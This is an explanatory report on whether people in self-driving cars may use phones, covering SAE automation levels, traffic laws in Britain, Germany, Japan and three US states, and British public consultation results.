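# Should a person in a self-driving car be allowed to use a phone? Public views on attention and supervision

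## Drivers, passengers and levels of automation

Whether a person in a self-driving car should be allowed to use a phone depends mostly on that person's role. In some cars that steer and brake on their own, the person behind the wheel is still the driver and has to watch the road the whole time. In others, the person may look away but must be able to drive again within seconds. In a robotaxi, which has no driver, the person is a passenger and has about as much to do with the driving as someone on a bus. People call all of these cars "self-driving", and the first two kinds can look identical from the outside.

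### What each level leaves to the person

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual way to classify cars by level of automation. The standard, which this association of engineers wrote with the International Organization for Standardization, has six levels, from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5. "Driving" here means steering, braking, accelerating, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing where to go.

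At Level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but it can recognise only some of what happens on a road. The human does the rest: watches the road and the car, and steps in unprompted when something goes wrong. That is supervision, and technology that depends on it is driver assistance, however well the car seems to manage alone. (Level 1 is a lesser form, which either steers or controls the speed.)

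A Level 3, or conditionally automated, car has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, including watching the road, while switched on. The person may stop watching but must stay able to drive and must respond to a takeover request, the car's signal that a human has to resume driving. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. SAE International calls this duty to be ready "receptivity" and uses a telephone to explain how it differs from supervision, since someone who hears a phone ring has not necessarily been watching it.

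Readiness also includes responding to obvious failures when the car makes no request. The person should feel a front tyre burst and the car pull hard to the left, and act, but nobody expects them to notice the glass dropping out of a door mirror.

A Level 4, or highly automated, car brings itself to a safe stop without human help when a part breaks or it is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Anyone on board is therefore a passenger, even in the driver's seat. A system that works only on motorways will still alert the passenger before the exit, because someone has to drive from there, but if the passenger is asleep, the car stops safely and the trip ends early. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips on which a person must drive when prompted to keep the trip safe from those on which they must do so only to reach the destination. Missing a prompt while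 absorbed in a phone is dangerous only on the first kind of trip.

A Level 5 car is fully automated and no longer restricted in where and when it can drive itself, so it can go anywhere a typically skilled human could drive. As at Level 4, the person has no duties while the system is on.

A level of automation applies to the feature in use, and one car can have features at several levels. The same car might offer Level 2 on the highway, Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 4 in a car park, so the person's role can change two or three times in one trip. The role doesn't depend on how well the person performs it. A driver who fails to watch the road is still the driver, and a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still responsible for responding to a takeover request. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International acknowledges that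 outsiders could not establish it with any set of tests. SAE also calls its levels technical rather than legal. They describe what a design relies on the person to do, but don't settle what the law or the public should let that person do.

Drivers can supervise a car without watching the road every second. SAE International still counts drivers of ordinary cars as monitoring the road when they look away briefly to tune a radio or adjust the heating. Drivers of hands-free Level 2 cars may have less leeway, and they cannot expect to get work done at the wheel. *Freihändiges Fahren mit Fahrerassistenzsystemen (SAE Level 2)* (2025), a position paper from the German motoring club ADAC, points out that the driver monitoring international rules prescribe for these cars tolerates fewer side activities than people commonly engage in when they do all the driving themselves.

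### The limits of the system

Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 works only within certain limits, which engineers call its operational design domain. These limits can apply to the type of road, weather, light, speed and region. Examples in the standard include a system for slow motorway traffic in fair weather with good lane markings, and a vehicle that runs only on a military base, by day, at no more than 25 mph.

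The limits matter to someone using a phone because they determine when that person's role changes. When a jam clears and traffic speeds up, for example, someone who was reading has to drive again. At Levels 3 and 4 the system detects that a limit is coming, but at Level 2 the human also has to judge whether the system can still handle the road.

A higher level of automation does not necessarily mean a more sophisticated car. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 system that can handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, but its user has more to do than the shuttle's passengers.

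### "Highly automated" means two different things

In *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, Gasser, Arzt and colleagues defined categories of automation for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), in a table dated September 2010. Under "high automation", the driver does not have to watch all the time but must take over when prompted, with enough warning. Under "full automation", the car reaches a safe state by itself if the driver does not respond. SAE International largely adopted these categories in 2014, but added one at the top and changed the names. "High automation", which had described what SAE calls Level 3, became the name for Level 4.

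Many Germans kept the older terms. The German Federal Government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, a set of questions and answers for the public, refers to the SAE levels but calls Level 3 "high automation" and Level 4 "full automation". *Entwicklungskooperation von Bosch und Cariad*, from VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, does the same and adds that the driver may read a newspaper at Level 3 and sleep at Level 4. In 2021, according to the law firm Ashurst, BASt published a simpler scheme with three modes: assisted (Level 2), automated (Level 3) and autonomous (Levels 4 and 5).

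| Level | SAE name | Common German name | The person's task while the system is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Partial automation | Supervision: watch throughout, step in unprompted |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | High automation | Readiness: respond to a takeover request or an obvious failure |
| 4 | High driving automation | Full automation | None |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Autonomous driving | None |

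Surveys that use the same label for a car can't safely be compared if their respondents understood it differently. Suppose that half of a German sample and half of an American one approve of texting in a "highly automated" car. The Germans may have pictured someone who must take the wheel within seconds, and the Americans someone who never has to. The percentages would match even though the two groups disagreed. Surveys also often use "fully automated" for a Level 4 vehicle confined to one city centre, which SAE International considers wrong. "Self-driving" is even less precise, and the SAE standard avoids it. It is safer to compare surveys by what they told respondents about the human's duties than by what they called the car.

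### Which person, and which phone

Surveys often ask about "the person in the car" without distinguishing between types of occupant. The person in the driver's seat of a private car may change roles during a trip, driving to the motorway, then supervising, standing ready or simply riding, then driving again. A robotaxi rider is a passenger for the whole trip. The car's steering wheel and pedals may be absent or switched off, and the rider may be able to do no more than demand a stop.

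A safety operator is an employee who sits in a test car to watch it and intervene when needed. Supervision is the operator's whole job, even when the car's makers intend the system to run without it. According to SAE International, having a test driver watch such a car does not reduce it to Level 2. The arrangement is older than any robotaxi service. Gasser and colleagues describe "Leonie", a research car that was driving itself round the Braunschweig ring road in 2010 with a human on board, ready to step in at any time. If a survey respondent agrees that "the human should keep watching the road", the meaning of that answer depends heavily on whether the respondent was picturing a safety operator or a commuter in the back of a robotaxi.

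Devices also differ in what they demand of the person using them. A hand-held phone takes up a hand and, for texting, the eyes. A hands-free call leaves both free but still takes some attention. A built-in screen needs no holding, and the carmaker controls what it shows. Thubron reports in *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles* that switching on Drive Pilot, the company's Level 3 system, unlocked games and video on the central display, while a camera checked that the person was ready to take over. The carmaker has no such control over a hand-held phone. Traffic law makes its own distinctions between these devices, as do some survey researchers. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026), a survey for Britain's Department for Transport, treated using a hand-held phone and watching television on a built-in screen as separate activities. Because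 the two differ, a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

### One text message in three cars

Take a message that needs about ten seconds to read and answer.

The driver of a Level 2 car has to wait to use a phone. Mercedes-Benz's new Hands-Free Highway Assist works at up to 85 mph, a speed at which the car covers about 380 metres in ten seconds. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel, but a camera tracks their eyes. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a test drive in which the car failed to detect another one coming up fast in the left lane and tried to move into its path, and the reporter had to grab the wheel. A system cannot warn the driver about a danger it has not detected, so a driver halfway through a text would have noticed the other car only by happening to look up.

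In a Level 3 car, the driver may answer the phone while the system is driving. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h. The Czech report *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* says the driver could turn to communication or digital content. If the traffic clears during a call, the system issues a takeover request, and the driver must put the phone down and resume driving within the time allowed. Finishing a sentence first uses some of that time. If the driver misses the request, some cars will stop in their own lane and turn on the hazard lights, which is better than driving on but leaves the car in a bad place to stop. The driver may not sleep, and should not become so absorbed in the phone that they miss the request.

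A rider in a robotaxi may text or doze off, because if a part fails, the system turns on the hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for assistance. When the same car has a safety operator in the front seat, the rider in the back may still text, but the operator may not.

### What the public can buy or ride in

The cars that people can own in late 2026 offer driver assistance, according to Engadget. Ford, General Motors and BMW all have systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways while they keep watching. Mercedes-Benz will join them in the United States, with early access for selected owners in California in December 2026 and a release in the rest of the country in spring 2027, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also needs the driver's full attention.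 In the European Union, only the Netherlands and Lithuania had approved it when Auto.cz published *Samočinně po městě už letos, slibuje Mercedes-Benz. Zatím však jen v Německu*.

Level 3 systems have become less available. Drive Pilot was the only one on sale to American drivers, and it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reported that Mercedes-Benz was leaving it out of the new S-Class because of its cost and its limited benefit to customers. BMW offered its own system, Personal Pilot, from 2024 to mid-2026, then dropped it for lack of demand. Both companies still intend to return to Level 3, and BMW's head of development pointed to quick progress in China. Most people who answer a survey about Level 3 cars have probably never sat in one.

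The public can ride in Level 4 cars as passengers. Waymo and Zoox carry passengers in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, and the National Law Review also lists Los Angeles, Miami and Phoenix as cities where self-driving fleets are expanding. Riders summon these cars with a smartphone, so they already have a phone in hand when they get in.

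## What traffic law says about phones in automated cars

Legislators wrote most phone bans for drivers, at a time when every moving car had one. Whether a ban applies to someone in a car that drives itself depends on whom the law counts as the driver, and countries have settled that differently. Five questions, taken in order, give the answer for any place and any car:

1. Who is the driver while the system is on? It may be the person in the driver's seat, the person who switched the system on, the system itself, or nobody in the car.
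2. Does the phone ban apply to that person? Some bans cover holding a phone for almost any purpose, others only typing and reading.
3. Is there an exemption for an engaged automated driving system?
4. What duty of readiness remains? Someone who may use a phone may still have to respond to a takeover request.
5. Who is penalised? Texting is one offence and running a red light is another, and the same person does not have to answer for both.

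The person at the wheel of a Level 2 car is the driver, so the ordinary phone ban applies. Exemptions for automated driving do not cover driver assistance. A robotaxi rider is not driving, so a ban on drivers using phones does not apply to them. Countries disagree mainly about Level 3 cars.

### The Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty of 1968, limits the traffic laws many countries can make. Germany and Britain belong to it. Japan and the United States belong only to the older Geneva Convention of 1949, which has no rule on phones.

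Article 8 of the Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Under paragraph 6, in force since 2006, drivers must keep any activity other than driving to a minimum, and member countries must ban them from using a hand-held phone while the vehicle is moving. Hands-free calls and built-in screens are covered only by the general duty to minimise other activities, which gives governments more discretion over them.

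Two later amendments allowed for automation. Since March 2016, a system that influences how a car drives has been compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets international vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A car still needed a driver, but Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, allows an automated driving system to satisfy that requirement if it complies with the technical rules and with national law on the operation of such vehicles. The article has effect only in the country whose law applies.

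Neither amendment changed the paragraph on phones. A member country can therefore allow use of the built-in screen fairly easily, but before it allows a hand-held phone in a Level 3 car, it needs a reason why the person in the driver's seat is not a "driver" for that purpose. By 2018 the UN forum that oversees the convention had accepted two conditions for non-driving activities in a car that does not need the person to drive. The activity must not prevent the person from responding to a takeover request, and it must be consistent with the prescribed use of the system. These conditions are guidance and do not repeal the phone ban.

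### Britain: the screen but not the phone

Britain has banned drivers from using hand-held phones since December 2003, under regulation 110 of *The Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986*. Until 2022 the ban covered only interactive communication, according to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) (Amendment) (No. 2)* (2022). Ministers then widened it to include uses such as taking a photo or searching for stored music. Since 25 March 2022, "using" a phone has included lighting up the screen, checking the time, rejecting a call and drafting a text, even if the driver doesn't send it. A phone counts as hand-held if the person using it holds it at any point.

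The regulation has three exemptions. A driver may call the emergency services in a genuine emergency when stopping would be unsafe or impracticable, make a contactless payment in a stationary vehicle, and use a phone to park the car by remote control from no more than six metres away. The parking exemption applies only while the driver keeps the control on the phone continuously active. None of the three covers a person whose automated driving system is on, but the parking exemption, added in 2018, shows that ministers can write an exception for a new vehicle function.

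British law also bans anyone supervising a learner from using a hand-held phone while the learner drives. The ban therefore already covers some people who are supervising the driving but not doing it themselves.

*The Highway Code*, the official guide to the rules of the road, now covers self-driving vehicles. While such a vehicle is driving itself in a valid situation, the person in the driver's seat is not responsible for how it drives and does not have to monitor it. They may look away from the road and view content on the built-in screen. They must always be able and ready to take control when the vehicle prompts them, for example by staying awake and in the driving seat. Other laws still apply, including regulation 110.

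To make use of the built-in screen legal, the government had to modify a different rule, regulation 109, which restricts what drivers may see on a screen. SCL's *Government responds to consultation about automated vehicles and Highway Code* describes the plan to let drivers view material unrelated to driving on the car's own system while keeping hand-held phones illegal. The official bulletin *A new section for self-driving vehicles has been added* explained that phones would stay banned because research had found them more distracting.

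There is also a practical reason to treat handheld phones differently from built-in screens. A built-in screen switches off automatically when the car issues a takeover request, according to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from the Department for Transport. A handheld phone stays on. Regulation 110 may not apply to a phone in a cradle, because nobody is holding it, but the relaxation for built-in equipment does not permit watching a film on it.

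The Highway Code passage applies only to vehicles on an official list, and the government page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still listed none in May 2026. So anyone driving on British roads with driver assistance switched on must follow the ordinary rules on screens and phones.

### The user-in-charge

Parliament passed a fuller scheme, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, in May 2024. The Act centres on the user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is on.

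Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately, so a car that depends on supervision cannot qualify. The user-in-charge of a car that does qualify therefore has no duty to watch the road. Readers might naturally conclude that this person is no longer the driver and can pick up a phone.

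Section 49 of the Act rules out that conclusion by treating the user-in-charge as the driver, and as driving the vehicle, for the purposes of any legislation. Section 47 nevertheless removes the user-in-charge's liability for offences that arise from the way the vehicle is driven.

If a car drives itself through a red light while its user-in-charge is texting on a hand-held phone, the user-in-charge is not liable for the red light but still commits an offence by texting, because that is their own conduct. The call for evidence states, "Mobile phone use remains prohibited." The user-in-charge also needs a licence and must stay within the limits for alcohol and drugs. Moving to the back seat would not make texting legal, because the person keeps the same legal position until somebody else takes over or the feature is off.

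A user-in-charge can lose this protection partway through a message. When the car issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, they have a set time to resume control. After that, they are responsible for the driving even if they are still using the phone. An exception applies if the car fails to deal safely with the missed handover. Anyone who claims the immunity in court must prove that they were a user-in-charge at the time and, normally, that the car had made no proper request or that the period for responding had not expired.

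The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not fix the length of the transition period. According to the call for evidence, a UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, which has become a benchmark in practice. The car must keep driving safely during that time. Ten seconds would also be enough to finish the short message described in the previous section, which is one reason to worry about how people would use the time.

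The British government's current position is to ban phones in self-driving cars, but ministers can change this rule without a new Act. Section 50 allows them to alter how existing traffic legislation applies to a user-in-charge. In a call for evidence published on 4 December 2025 (*Written statement to Parliament*, 2025), the government asked whether ministers should lift any of the present prohibitions on non-driving activities.

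Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. In August 2024 the official text of the Act still marked the user-in-charge provisions as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The part under which ministers can authorise vehicles was still prospective in June 2026. Nobody can be a user-in-charge without an authorised vehicle, even if the other provisions are in force. Ministers cannot authorise a vehicle until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, and techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the autumn of 2026, lists that statement as still awaiting approval by Parliament. The technology trade body expected the remaining consultation around the turn of the year.

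Passenger services are further ahead, as most of the rules on permits for them took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) provides for vehicles without a safety driver, whereas a trial needs a safety driver who is ready, able and willing to resume control. Regulation 110 does not cover passengers in the back of either vehicle, so they may text.

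### Germany: permission to look away

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) in June 2017 to allow people to use "highly or fully automated driving functions". These terms have their older German sense, and the Act still requires someone in the driver's seat who can take over.

Under section 1a, anyone who activates such a function and uses it to control the vehicle is the driver, even while not steering by hand. Section 1b allows that driver to turn away from the traffic and from controlling the vehicle, but they must stay alert enough to resume at any time. They must take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. For example, a driver reading on the motorway may ignore the traffic but must take over in a downpour if the manufacturer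 has ruled out using the system in heavy rain.

The phone ban is in a different text, section 23(1a) of the road traffic regulations (*Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*), October 2017 version. Drivers may use an electronic device only if they do not pick it up or hold it, and only by voice or with a brief glance suited to the conditions. The rule covers phones, tablets and built-in touchscreens. It contains no express exemption for a driver whose automated system is on.

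The two texts do not fit together well. A limit of one brief glance makes little sense for a driver who is allowed to turn away from the road, and an Act outranks regulations, so the permission in section 1b should prevail for the built-in screen. The law is less clear on hand-held phones. Permission to turn away can be read as including permission to do something with one's hands, or section 1b can be read as dealing only with attention and the ban as dealing with holding a device, in which case a driver can comply with both by leaving the phone in its holder. Under that stricter interpretation, a driver may read a newspaper, which German engineers give as an example of Level 3 leisure, because it is not an electronic device, but reading the same article on a hand-held phone could bring a 100-euro fine and a penalty point.

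Germany has had separate rules for Level 4 vehicles since July 2021. These vehicles can operate in approved areas without a driver on board, overseen by a "technical supervisor" who may be elsewhere and can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre. The phone ban does not apply to their passengers.

### Japan: an express exemption

Japan dealt with the conflict by amending its Road Traffic Act. The amendments took effect on 1 April 2020, in time for the first Level 3 cars. Under the amended Act, using an automated driving system counts as driving, so the person in the driver's seat is still the driver, as in Germany and under the British scheme.

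Drivers in Japan ordinarily may not make calls on a hand-held phone or stare at a phone or dashboard screen while the car is moving. Article 71-4-2 lifts that ban for a driver using an automated driving system if the vehicle is in proper working order and the system is operating within its approved conditions of use. The driver must also be able to notice at once if either of those things changes, and to take over the controls reliably.

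A person in a Japanese Level 3 car may hold a phone and text in a traffic jam, as long as they can put it down and drive. If they are too absorbed to notice the takeover request, they no longer meet the third condition, and the ordinary ban applies again. They may not sleep, for the same reason. Japan requires the driver to be ready to take over but lets them choose the device, whereas Britain bans the device because it might make them less ready.

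Vehicles that need no driver come under a separate permit system, in force since April 2023.

### Three American states

In the United States, the states decide who may text at the wheel, and some made exceptions for automated cars long before the public could buy one. Nevada's legislature did so in 2011. Its ban on using a hand-held phone while driving does not apply to a person whose vehicle is driving autonomously as authorised by law, because that person is not considered to be operating the vehicle for the purposes of the ban.

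Florida's ban on texting does not apply to someone operating an autonomous vehicle with the automated driving system engaged, and its restriction on video visible from the driver's seat has a similar exception. Under a later law, in force since July 2019, the engaged system itself generally counts as the operator. Florida defines an automated driving system as one that can perform the entire driving task, so driver assistance does not qualify.

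California's hand-held phone law, section 23123.5 of the Vehicle Code, has no such exemption. The current version, from 2017, bans driving while holding and operating a phone, but it does not cover equipment that the manufacturer built into the vehicle. California's 2012 legislation on autonomous vehicles defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever engaged the technology. The natural reading is that a Level 3 user in California may not hold and operate a phone.

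The difference affected owners of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which worked in both California and Nevada. They could use the feature in the same kind of traffic in either state, but only those in Nevada could cite an exemption for picking up a phone.

### The claim that Tesla drivers may text

At Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, chief executive Elon Musk said the company was almost comfortable letting owners text while using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 driver assistance system. He expected Tesla to allow it within a month or two, after looking at the safety statistics. Rogelberg (2025) reported these remarks, and a firmer statement Musk made in early December, in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*.

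Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive* confirms the second statement by reproducing the post, dated 4 December 2025. An owner had noticed that the latest version of the software didn't warn him when he looked at his phone, and he asked whether he could text and drive. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

That was wrong as a description of the law, because texting at the wheel was illegal everywhere except Montana, according to the federal figures that Rogelberg cites. None of the three state laws above makes an exception for quiet traffic, and the exemptions in Nevada and Florida do not cover driver assistance. The owner had noticed a change in how strictly the car monitored him, but relaxing Tesla's camera warnings does not lift a state's texting ban.

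In the Model Y manual, Tesla also told owners not to use hand-held devices with Autopilot, its more basic driver assistance, and described a warning that appears if the cabin camera detects one. Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times, as Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

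Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Rogelberg that safety assessments of such systems assume the human is taking part. Once that person starts texting, the assessments no longer apply. This is a problem for the plan to consult the safety statistics first, because figures from drivers who were supposed to be watching, and whom the car warned when they weren't, are poor evidence of how safe the same car would be with drivers who were allowed to text.

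*Elon Musk said Tesla FSD will let drivers use their phones* (McNamara, 2025) reports that police in Illinois, Arizona and New York disagreed with Musk. The report is thin and second-hand, but it agrees with the law, since all three states ban texting at the wheel. Police in Parker, Colorado, made a better-documented statement in August 2026, after officers stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone and the driver blamed the software. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* quotes the department's reply: "Driver assistance technology does not replace the driver." The case was about speed, but the police were addressing who is driving, and a texting case would also depend on that.

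Federal regulators were already examining the system for other reasons. In a letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information about manoeuvres that might have broken traffic laws, including how the cars responded to signals and lane markings. Musk wrote his post a day later, so the letter cannot be a reply to it, though some accounts of the dispute place the two together. By then the agency was looking at 62 complaints, according to Ott. NHTSA can act on unsafe vehicles, but the states make the rules for drivers, so permission to text would have to come from them.

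### The rules compared

Survey respondents who are told to assume that current traffic law applies must follow different rules depending on where they live. For a Level 3 car, a Japanese respondent who applies the law accurately can approve of texting on a hand-held phone, while a British one has to reject the phone but accept the built-in screen. A German respondent could defend either answer about the phone. Americans would need to know their state's law, and everyone would need to know whether the imagined car is Level 3 or only looks like it.

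The table covers the person in the driver's seat while the system is on, except where it mentions passengers. "If ready" means the person must still be able to take over.

| Place | Type of car | Hand-held phone | Built-in screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six places below | Driver assistance (Level 2) | No texting | Limits vary; the driver must keep watching the road |
| Britain | Listed self-driving car (none on the list in May 2026) | No | Yes, if ready |
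| Germany | Conditionally automated (Level 3) | Unclear: no express exemption from the ban | Yes, if ready |
| Japan | Conditionally automated (Level 3) | Yes, if ready | Yes, if ready |
| Nevada | Conditionally automated (Level 3), where authorised | Yes, if ready | Outside the phone ban |
| Florida | Conditionally automated (Level 3) | Yes, if ready | Yes, if ready |
| California | Conditionally automated (Level 3) | No exemption from the ban | Outside the phone ban |
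| All six places | Robotaxi (Level 4), passenger | Yes | Yes |

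## What people think should be allowed, and whether present law changes their answer

A short search of the web, academic preprints and the news turned up no survey that asked a representative sample of the public whether someone in a highly or fully automated car should be allowed to use a phone. It also turned up none that tested whether present law changes people's views on phones in self-driving cars by asking some people to assume that the law applies and others to set it aside. Such surveys may still exist.

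The closest evidence comes from consultations that British public bodies ran between 2018 and 2021. In the two whose answers were counted, more respondents opposed non-driving activities than supported them, even when the car needed a human only to respond to a takeover request. Respondents chose to take part, so the consultations are a better guide to the arguments than to how many people accept them.

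### Three meanings of "allowed"

Someone who says that texting in a self-driving car should not be allowed may be describing current law, proposing what the law should be, or judging that texting there is wrong regardless of the law. One person can hold a different view on each. A British driver might know that the ban on hand-held phones covers self-driving cars, want Parliament to lift it, and still think it irresponsible to text with children in the back seat. If a survey asks only one yes-or-no question, the researcher cannot tell which of these views an answer expresses.

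The word "should" prompts people to consider what the law ought to be or what is right. Telling them to assume that present traffic law applies turns their attention back to the law as it stands. They remember that using a phone at the wheel is illegal, so "yes" starts to look like a wrong answer, or like approval of an offence. People who think the ban is out of date then give the same answer, "no", as people who think it is wise.

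Some of the law's influence on people's answers is reasonable. A respondent may take the ban as a sign that experts found phones dangerous, or believe that drivers should obey a bad rule until somebody changes it. If support for allowing phone use falls after a question mentions the law, these reasons could explain it, but so could respondents misreading the question.

Respondents' answers also depend on what they think the law is. A Japanese respondent who knows only the ordinary phone ban will probably say that texting in a Level 3 car should not be allowed, although Japanese law permits it. Telling respondents to set the law aside creates another problem, because some will imagine a new rule and others a road with no rules, where nobody is held responsible for a crash.

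The Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021) contains a small example of people confusing what should be allowed with what the law allows now. The department had asked whether drivers should be allowed to do other things in a car that the law did not recognise as automated, and some respondents objected that those activities might not be legal.

### How to measure the effect of the law

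Suppose a polling firm randomly assigns 2,000 people to four groups of 500. (All the results in this example are invented.) Two groups read about a fully automated car (Level 5) and two about a highly automated one (Level 4). For each car, one group reads that present traffic law applies, and the other that lawmakers are free to write a new rule. Everyone then answers the same question: should the person in the driver's seat be allowed to text on a hand-held phone while the car is driving itself?

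| Car | Would allow the phone, law set aside (invented) | Would allow the phone, present law applies (invented) | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 70% | 40% | −30 points |
| Highly automated | 50% | 30% | −20 points |

The law lowers permission by 30 points for the fully automated car and by 20 points for the highly automated one. Because chance decides who lands in which group, each effect has a margin of error. For a share *p* in a group of *n* people, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variances of separate groups add up. For the fully automated car, the 95% margin is therefore

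1.96 × √[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 500] = 0.059, or 5.9 points.

The margin for the highly automated car is also 5.9 points. Both effects are far too large for chance to explain.

Whether the law matters more for one car than for the other is harder to establish. The two effects differ by 10 points, and the margin for that difference has to include the uncertainty of all four groups:

1.96 × √[(0.21 + 0.24 + 0.25 + 0.21) / 500] = 0.084, or 8.4 points.

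The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 18.4 points. The experiment would suggest that the law has a larger effect on views of the fully automated car, but how much larger would remain very uncertain. With only 100 people in each group, the margin of error would be almost 19 points, and the experiment could not distinguish a 10-point difference from zero.

The conclusion also depends on the scale. Among people who would otherwise permit the phone, the law changes the answer of 43% for the fully automated car (30 out of 70) and 40% for the highly automated one (20 out of 50). On this scale, the law has nearly the same effect for both cars. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results.

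Each person should see only one version of the question, because anyone who sees both will guess what the researchers want to compare. After answering, respondents should say whether they think texting in such a car is legal now and whether the law should change. Those answers would help separate people who were reporting the law from people who agreed with it. An extra group could read the actual rule, to show how much of the effect comes from mistaken beliefs about it.

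Survey questions also need to describe the car carefully. The Department for Transport's *Rules on the safe use of automated vehicles* (2022) mentions research in which members of the public understood "self-driving" better than "automated". A survey could use "self-driving" as long as it also explained what the person in the car still had to do.

### What British consultees answered

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, and its Scottish counterpart ran the first of the British consultations from November 2018 to February 2019, while preparing the legislation that later created the user-in-charge. They asked whether the law should treat a Level 3 car as driver assistance and keep the ban on activities such as texting, or accept that people with little to do stop paying attention and let them use the car's own entertainment screen. The screen would cut out at a takeover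 request.

*Automated Vehicles* (2019), by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, reports responses on whether "the fallback" should "be permitted to undertake other activities" if international bodies approved Level 3 systems. The fallback is the human who must respond to a takeover request. Of the 178 people and organisations that responded to the consultation paper, 121 answered this question. Nineteen said yes, 63 said no, and 39 gave some other answer.

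In August 2020 the Department for Transport issued a call for evidence on automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a motorway lane at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). It received 186 responses. The department asked whether the driver "should be allowed to perform other activities" if their only duty was to be ready for a request to take back control, and 32% said yes.

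It then asked the same about a car that was not on the official list of automated vehicles. Support fell to 14%.

| Consultation | Situation | Yes | No | Other, don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, 2018–19 | Other activities at Level 3 | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Department for Transport, 2020 | Other activities with lane keeping on, if the driver need only be ready | 32% | 45% | 23% |
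| Department for Transport, 2020 | Other activities if the car is not legally listed as automated | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| Department for Transport, 2020 | An exception in the law for non-driving use of the built-in screen | 34% | 41% | 25% |

(The percentages for 2018–19 are shares of those who answered the question. The others are shares of all responses.)

The drop from 32% to 14% is the closest these consultations come to a test of the law's effect, because the second question changed the car's legal status. But it also changed what respondents could assume about safety, since ministers were to list a car only if they judged that it could drive itself safely. The most common reason respondents gave was the danger of not watching the road in a car that cannot safely drive itself, while others pointed out that the driver would remain legally responsible. Nobody can tell how much of the 18-point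 drop to attribute to each. The same people also answered both questions in order, so they could see the contrast between them.

The department described all of its results as majorities against permission, which overstates two of them. More than half of all respondents said no only in the case of the unlisted car. Among those who answered, 54% opposed other activities in general, and about half opposed an exception for built-in screens.

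When the department asked which activities were safe, 80 respondents commented. They most often suggested activities on the built-in screen, followed by reading books, using social media and replying to email. Most of those who mentioned phones accepted their use, although a minority would allow only hands-free calls, and others considered phones and tablets dangerous. This is weak evidence of support, because people who thought no activity was safe had little reason to answer.

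When the department asked which uses of the built-in screen were unsafe, 102 respondents commented. Texting, email, films and video games were among the activities that worried them most. Email was therefore near the top of both lists.

### Arguments for permission, limits and refusal

Consultees often expected the same behaviour from people in self-driving cars, even when they disagreed about the law. Two cited this behaviour as a reason to allow other activities. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that people in these cars would read, put on make-up and send email whether or not it was legal. Neckermann Strategic Advisors, a consultancy, thought it "patently absurd" to expect attention from people who cannot leave their phones alone even while driving.

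The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, also expected people to flout a ban, and concluded that authorising Level 3 cars at all would be "complete madness". Transport Systems Catapult, an innovation centre, expected the same but wanted to keep the ban because lifting it would send the wrong message to the public and to manufacturers. These consultees disagree about whether a rule that many people break is still worth having. It may be if it restrains enough of the others, so predictions of disobedience do not settle the question.

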